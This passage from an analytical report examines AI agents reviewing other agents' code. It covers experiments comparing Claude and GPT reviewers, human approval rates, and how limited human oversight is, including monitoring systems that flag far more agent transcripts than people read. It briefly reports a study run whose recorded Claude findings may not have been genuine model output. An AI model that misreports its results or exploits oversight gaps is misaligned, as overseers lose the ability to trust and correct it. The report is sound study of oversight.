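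The other hypothesis was that changing the provider would make a difference, in either direction. Switching from Claude to GPT-5.5 made the review worse. Claude's two-phase review did better on 13 faults, GPT-5.5's did better on none, and the two tied on 33. GPT-5.5's review had the same average as the builder's own tests, although it did better than them on bookings and worse on payments.

All the tests missed one loans fault in every run. The builder's tests and all three kinds of Claude review always caught the other 14 of the 15 faults. GPT-5.5 did not beat Claude on any fault, so it must have missed the loans fault every time too.

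The harness defect made valid tests crash, and Sion and April excluded those tests from the detection scores, which probably made the reviewers look slightly worse than they were. When they ran the excluded tests properly, Claude's two-phase review caught 221 of the 230, the builder's tests caught 196 and GPT-5.5 caught 200. Both conclusions held, with splits of 11 to 0 and 10 to 0.

The defect had a much larger effect on decisions to block a release. The builder's program was correct in all 15 runs, so every block was a mistake.

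| Who wrote the tests | Correct programs blocked in the original runs | Blocked after the tests ran properly |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude, from the specification only | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Claude, with the code from the start | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Claude, specification then code | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, specification then code | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of false oracles but blocked no correct programs once its tests ran properly. This is possible because the researchers identified false oracles by running the tests on their reference program, and the builder's program could behave differently where the specification left a choice. The opposite happened in two runs, when Claude's tests required the service to accept passwords with characters that a computer can't encode. The tests counted as valid because the reference program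 happened to accept these passwords, but the gate blocked the builder's program, which didn't accept them.

### Nine hundred review sessions

Song asked reviewers to list errors instead of writing tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and each contained five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. The ten conditions varied the model, the context and whether the reviewer saw the original request, with 90 sessions in each.

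No other model was significantly better than a fresh Claude session on its own. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for the fresh Claude session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original session, so a different model did not help if it was weak.

The reviewers did find partly different errors. Two sessions with the same model shared 52 to 62% of the errors that either found, while two sessions with different models shared 37 to 46%. In the first run of the fresh-session reviews, with neither reviewer seeing the request, the 150 errors divided as follows:

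| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

If the two models' misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have been missed by both (94 × 86 ÷ 150), but the actual number was 65. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.31. The models shared many misses, but each still caught more than 20 errors that the other missed.

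Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference is statistically significant, but some of it must come from adding a better review, not just one from a different model. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Both pairs included the 56-error run. The Claude pair added one of the weaker runs, while the mixed pair added GPT-5.4's review, which found 64 errors on its own.

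Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a stronger test. On the 29 pieces of work with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference was 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3), so the true benefit of mixing could be zero. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the mixed pair's total by only 1.3 points. A check of another benchmark's published results also detected no benefit from mixing models.

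Song audited the records and disclosed several problems:

- One run of Claude reviewing in its original session may not be genuine model output. The script that saved the results already contained 92% of the findings word for word, so Song excluded the run.
- Song had scored 14 failed sessions with other models as reviews that found nothing, and excluded those too.
- The other Claude sessions have no raw model output, so nobody can check their records against what the model wrote.
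- Software matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. Naming the right line could earn credit even if the description was wrong.
- The answer key was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the software may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.
- GPT-5.4 could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its findings mentions the answer files, but this doesn't prove that it never saw them.

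The language mismatch could have hidden some of Claude's correct findings and exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. Partial overlap is still plausible, since two reviewers that each find fewer than half the errors will rarely find exactly the same ones, but the 14-point gain from mixing the models is much less certain.

### Why the studies disagree about using another model

Sion and April replaced one reviewer with another, while the strongest result in Song's study came from combining two reviewers. A replacement has to find more faults than the original reviewer, but an additional reviewer only has to find some that the original missed. GPT-5.5 could therefore, in principle, have failed as a replacement and still been useful as a second reviewer.

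In Sion and April's study, though, a second reviewer had little left to find, because Claude's two-phase review missed only nine of the 230 in the corrected results. Song's Claude review missed 94 of 150 errors, which left a second reviewer much more to find.

The two studies also tested different material. Sion and April used only software, while two-thirds of Song's material was tutorials and presentation scripts. In Song's study, a fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7% on code, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and the Claude session 24.5%. The studies therefore disagree less about code than their headline results suggest, although ten modules are too few to settle the question.

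Neither study separates the effect of a model being different from the effect of it being better or worse at reviewing. Sion and April compared one pair of models. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens per run and Claude about 126,000, so GPT-5.5 may have been less thorough. The additional tests it wrote after reading the code caught 119 of the 230, while Claude's caught 193. In Song's study, GPT-5.4 was both a different model and the strongest reviewer, and pairing it with Claude was not significantly better than using it twice.

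Separating these effects would require at least two models, each reviewing both its own work and the other's, with faults in both models' work. If one reviewer does better on both models' work, it is more capable, whereas if each does better on the other's work than on its own, using a different model helps. Xiang and colleagues used such a design for contest puzzles and saw mainly a difference in ability, but one of the builders produced only ten failures. BOBA-Bench had every combination of ten models, but its GPT reviewers rejected so much correct code that they weren't useful even when a different model had written it.

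Quilt, in a blog post about reviewing agents' work, calls a second model family "cheap insurance". That seems reasonable if the second model is about as capable as the first and its review is additional. Replacing a strong reviewer with a weaker one for variety could make things worse, as it did in Sion and April's study.

### Why seeded faults are easier to find than real ones

Reviewers in BOBA-Bench did far worse than Sion and April's reviewers, partly because the incorrect code in BOBA-Bench contained only faults that a builder had already missed. When builders and reviewers make correlated errors, those are the faults a reviewer is most likely to miss.

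Suppose a strong builder misses 5% of faults, a reviewer misses 20%, and the correlation is 0.4. The formula gives 4.5% as the share of faults that both miss. The reviewer would therefore catch 80% of faults overall but only 10% of those the builder missed. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that both studies' results could come from equally good reviewers.

The builder in Sion and April's study also understood the requirements and only left gaps in its tests. A fresh session of the same model could fill those gaps because it understood the requirements too. When a builder gets a requirement wrong, as many did in BOBA-Bench, another copy of the model can catch the error only if it understands something the first did not.

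Sion and April's scoring also helped, because they discarded any test that failed on their reference program before counting which faults the tests caught. A reviewer in BOBA-Bench had no reference program, so when its test failed, it had to decide whether the code or the test was wrong. A real team without a known correct version has the same problem.

Planted errors can also be hard to find. Song's reviewers found only 20 to 40% of them per session, depending on the condition. A fresh Claude session found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors about how something would work in its real setting. Recognising the second kind depends more on knowledge outside the code or text. Sion and April's services, by contrast, had short, precise specifications.

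A team could get a more realistic measure by testing reviewers on faults that its builder missed and someone found later. It would give each candidate reviewer the faulty and repaired versions in separate fresh contexts, then count how often the reviewer rejects the faulty version and accepts the repaired one. Recording which faults each pair of reviewers both missed would also show whether a second model catches additional faults in the team's own code.

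## What becomes of human approval when agents review agents?

If the builder and the reviewer both miss a fault, the person who approves the change is the last one who could stop it. Reading all the code would greatly reduce the time the agents save. If the person reads only the reviewer's findings and a few parts of the change, the approval helps only when that person knows or notices something the agents didn't.

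### What is left for a person to decide

Agents check code against its specification, so they have little reason to object when the specification itself is wrong. Suppose it requires the payment service to delete the label that identifies a retried payment after 24 hours. The builder implements this, the reviewer confirms it and every test passes. But one large shop retries Friday's failed payments on Monday, when the labels are gone, and some of its customers pay twice. Somebody who knew how that shop worked could have found the problem by reading one line of the specification.

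In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou, a developer who has agents review all his pull requests, describes this kind of knowledge as context that nobody wrote down. His examples include a customer who left because of an earlier version of a feature, and an agreement in a chat not to touch part of the code before a release. Even an agent that has read the whole project would not know about either.

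A person also has to accept or refuse the risks that no check covered, such as the simultaneous retries that Sion and April's reviewer couldn't test. That decision depends on what a double charge would cost, how quickly the company could refund it and how much a delay would hurt.

A person also has to answer for the release, since nobody can sue or dismiss an agent. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. They paid more attention to the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent, and wanted credible evidence that the code worked and someone clearly accountable for it.

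### One company's reviews before and after AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company gave the researchers records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers and took no part in the analysis.

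Engineers reached the target after ten months. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Pull requests had grown 3.1 times in number since early 2025 but reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
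| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. The median human reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so people don't seem to have singled them out for less attention.

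People didn't get faster at careful reviews. Among merged changes that received a comment from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful human review. Late in the period, it also began to merge some changes with AI review and automatic approval.

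The company merged a slightly smaller share of pull requests, down from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than expected from how busy they were.

These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they are weak evidence that less human review did no harm. A merge rate means little if approval has become easier to get. The share of pull requests reverted can fall because the total grows, and reverts per developer did rise, though more slowly than the number of pull requests. Neither measure captures faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to change later. He and colleagues make most of these points themselves. They also chose a company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see different results.

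### Open-source projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular GitHub projects. They found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% were reviewed only by agents. People helped review the remaining 16%.

The other 84% may include pull requests that people reviewed, because the researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if somebody had read it and silently approved it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests got a silent approval, so the number missed could be large.

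Human participation is also low on human-written code. In projects that had both kinds, people took part in 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. But on agent-written changes, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments included brief approvals such as "looks good to me", which Duma and colleagues put in the same category as detailed objections.

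*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used a stricter measure, formal review by a person other than the author, in the public projects of AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had such a review, and the rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused much of it.

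*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people wrote code with AI in open-source projects, those who owned little of a project's code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This suggests that people aren't skipping review only on safe changes. But people can also take longer over AI-written code when they do engage with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

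### What developers say they do

Pull request records can't show what someone was thinking when they clicked "approve". In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how they check the agents' work.

The most common method, used by 63% of these developers, was to compare the output with the requirements. The changed lines were inspected by 56%, and 38% relied on automated tests. Only 21% relied on another developer and 12% on another AI tool, so most had no separate reviewer, human or AI.

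Most respondents (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agents' code, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they sometimes let code through that they only partly understood, to save the time a rewrite would need. And 46% feared having to answer for code that they couldn't fully follow or had stopped seeing as their own.

Agents often stop to ask permission for an action, such as running a command or opening a file of passwords. The survey also covered these approvals, which never appear in a pull request. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference isn't statistically significant. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

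Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

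These are self-reports from volunteers. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly or submitted duplicate or incomplete forms. Some of those quick answers may have been genuine. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can also be sensible.

### Which changes should people read?

A team that can't read every change could let the reviewing agent choose which ones people read. Suppose agents produce 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, and the reviewer flags 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones, or six faulty and nine sound. People read those 15 and approve the other 85 unread, including the remaining four faulty changes.

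Alternatively, people could read the changes that would do the most damage if they were wrong. Suppose 15 of the 100 changes touch payments, logins or customer data, and three of the ten faults are among them. Or people could pick 15 changes at random. If the reviewer is equally good at finding faults in sensitive code and elsewhere, the average results are:

| What people read | Changes read | Faults seen, out of 10 | Sensitive faults seen, out of 3 |
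|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged changes | 15 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Changes to sensitive code | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| A random sample | 15 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Flagged changes and all sensitive ones | 27 | 7.2 | 3 |

Reading the flagged changes finds the most faults for the effort, but on average it misses more than one of the three that could cost customers money. Reading by risk finds all three but misses the other seven faults. Combining the two methods, as in the last row, takes less than twice the reading because some of the sensitive changes were already flagged. The combined method depends on the team knowing which changes are sensitive, and a harmless-looking change elsewhere can still break payments.

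People find few faults by reading a random sample of unflagged changes, but they can use it to estimate how many the reviewer misses. If they read 15 of the 85 unflagged changes in a batch, they have about a 55% chance of seeing at least one of the four faults among the 85. After ten batches like this, they would have read 150 unflagged changes and found about seven faults, or nearly 5%. At that rate, all 850 unflagged changes would contain about 40 missed faults, compared with the 60 that the reviewer flagged. Without the sample, the team would know only about the 60 and might think the reviewer was catching almost everything.

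The reviewer in the example is also much better than any in BOBA-Bench. If it had the error rates of Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, people would read about nine changes and see two of the ten faults. All these figures hold only if people recognise every fault in the changes they read.

Even the flagged cases can be too many for people to read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. AI agents often do a first review of the flagged transcripts. The transcripts are records of what agents did rather than pull requests, but the figures show how little a person may see when software makes both the first and second selection.

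### When screening slows the work down

A more cautious team might send work the reviewer rejects back to the builder and have people read everything it passes. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, worked out when this helps. In their mathematical model, AI workers produce changes, and each change goes either to an AI judge or directly to a person. The judge sends rejected work back to be redone and passes the rest on to people, who make the final decision and are assumed never to make mistakes.

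Let a be the share of changes that are faulty, b the share of sound changes that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of faulty changes that it wrongly passes. Then:

**Share passed = (1 − a)(1 − b) + am**

**Share of passed changes that are sound = (1 − a)(1 − b) ÷ share passed**

With the numbers from the screening example, a is 0.1, b is 0.1 and m is 0.4. The judge passes 85% of changes (0.81 + 0.04), and 95% of those are sound (0.81 ÷ 0.85). Without the judge, 90% of the changes people read would be sound. The judge therefore lets people approve about 6% more changes for the same amount of reading. But of every 100 changes, it also sends back 9 sound ones, which the builders have to redo.

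Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is short of time. Suppose the builders can produce 100 changes a day, including the ones they redo, and the judge can handle them all. Applying the model gives:

| Changes people can read per day | Approved with no screening | Approved with everything screened | Best share to screen | Approved at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 47.6 | 100% | 47.6 |
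| 90 | 81 | 81 | 67% | 84 |
| 100 | 90 | 81 | 0% | 90 |

When people can read only 50 changes, the builders have time to redo sound work that the judge needlessly rejects, without any meaningful loss. When people can read all 100, every needless rejection wastes a change that a person would have approved. Between these two limits, it is best to screen some changes and send the others directly to people. Lin and Zhang conclude that a team can't use a judge's accuracy alone to decide whether to use the judge.

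Most software teams using agents are probably nearer the top row, since reviewing was the bottleneck at the company He and colleagues studied. Even in that row, screening lets people approve only 6% more changes. The large saving in the earlier example, from 100 changes to 15, came from people not reading what the reviewer had passed, so a team that still has a person check every change can't have that saving.

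Hiring more human reviewers may not be a lasting solution. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows mathematically that if the volume of work grows at a compound rate and review capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, the volume eventually exceeds that capacity. It recommends limiting how much people can submit, for instance by attaching a cost to each submission under the submitter's own name. A software team could apply this by capping the number of agent-written pull requests each developer can have open.

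### Does an agent count as the second person?

Some organisations must have a second person approve a change, however much they trust their reviewing agent. NIST wrote its separation-of-duties control, AC-5, for individuals and roles, and Missouri's policy requires different individuals to do development and testing. On a literal reading, an agent isn't an individual, so its approval wouldn't be enough.

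AC-5, the NIST control on separation of duties, is also meant to stop anyone from abusing a system alone. A developer who can start the builder, change the reviewer's instructions and merge the result can still abuse the system without anyone else's help, although the reviewing agent could catch an honest mistake.

A company that handles card payments also has to consider the code review requirement in PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. GitHub has an option to count Copilot's approval, but an auditor may not accept that approval. A team under such rules should ask its assessor before turning the option on. In the meantime, it is safer to require approval from a named person who neither wrote nor requested the change.

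### Better judgement or a formality?

Danjou thinks agents have made his approval more useful. He hasn't read a full pull request line by line in weeks. Several review agents look for faults in each change from different angles, and he then checks whether it fits what he knows about the company. He admits that the agents share blind spots because they run on the same underlying model, and that he can't prove they catch more than he would alone. He relies on automatic checks that he wrote and read himself, and on his own final review.

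His company, Mergify, sells software that automates merging, as he mentions in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, so he has an interest in quicker approvals. But others describe a similar change in their work. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani says he has agents sort the pull requests that arrive at his open-source projects, and that the remaining constraint is a person's confidence that a change is right. In *AI-driven Software Development*, Mandl and Mandl (2026) expect people to keep setting goals, reviewing security and approving releases while agents do more of the rest, though they propose a framework without testing it.

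The opposing view is that people asked to approve too much stop examining what they approve. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* says that a surge in AI-assisted code weakened the company's guarantee that a second person would check each change. Senior reviewers had to switch between several large changes a day, and the company warns that faults get through because the process no longer lets people think properly, not because they are negligent. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the less often an automatic system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures. A more reliable reviewer agent could therefore leave its human supervisor less able to catch its mistakes.

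Security and AI vendors quoted in IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* recommend combining human and AI review. Both sides could accept that, since their disagreement is about what human review should involve.

The records from He and colleagues fit the pessimistic view better. If AI reviews had freed people to think harder about each change, we might expect them to write more comments, but the number of comments per person stayed the same while silent approvals doubled. This isn't conclusive, because a silent approval could be a check like Danjou's that found nothing wrong, or a click by somebody who hadn't opened the file.

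A team could test whether its human approvers add judgement, just as it tests its reviewer. It might occasionally submit a change that meets the specification but breaks an unwritten agreement. For example, the change might shorten the life of a payment label when everyone on the team knows that one shop retries on Mondays. The reviewer would have no reason to object. If the approver also lets the change through, human approval isn't adding the judgement it was kept for. The server should block the merge during the test in case nobody notices the problem.
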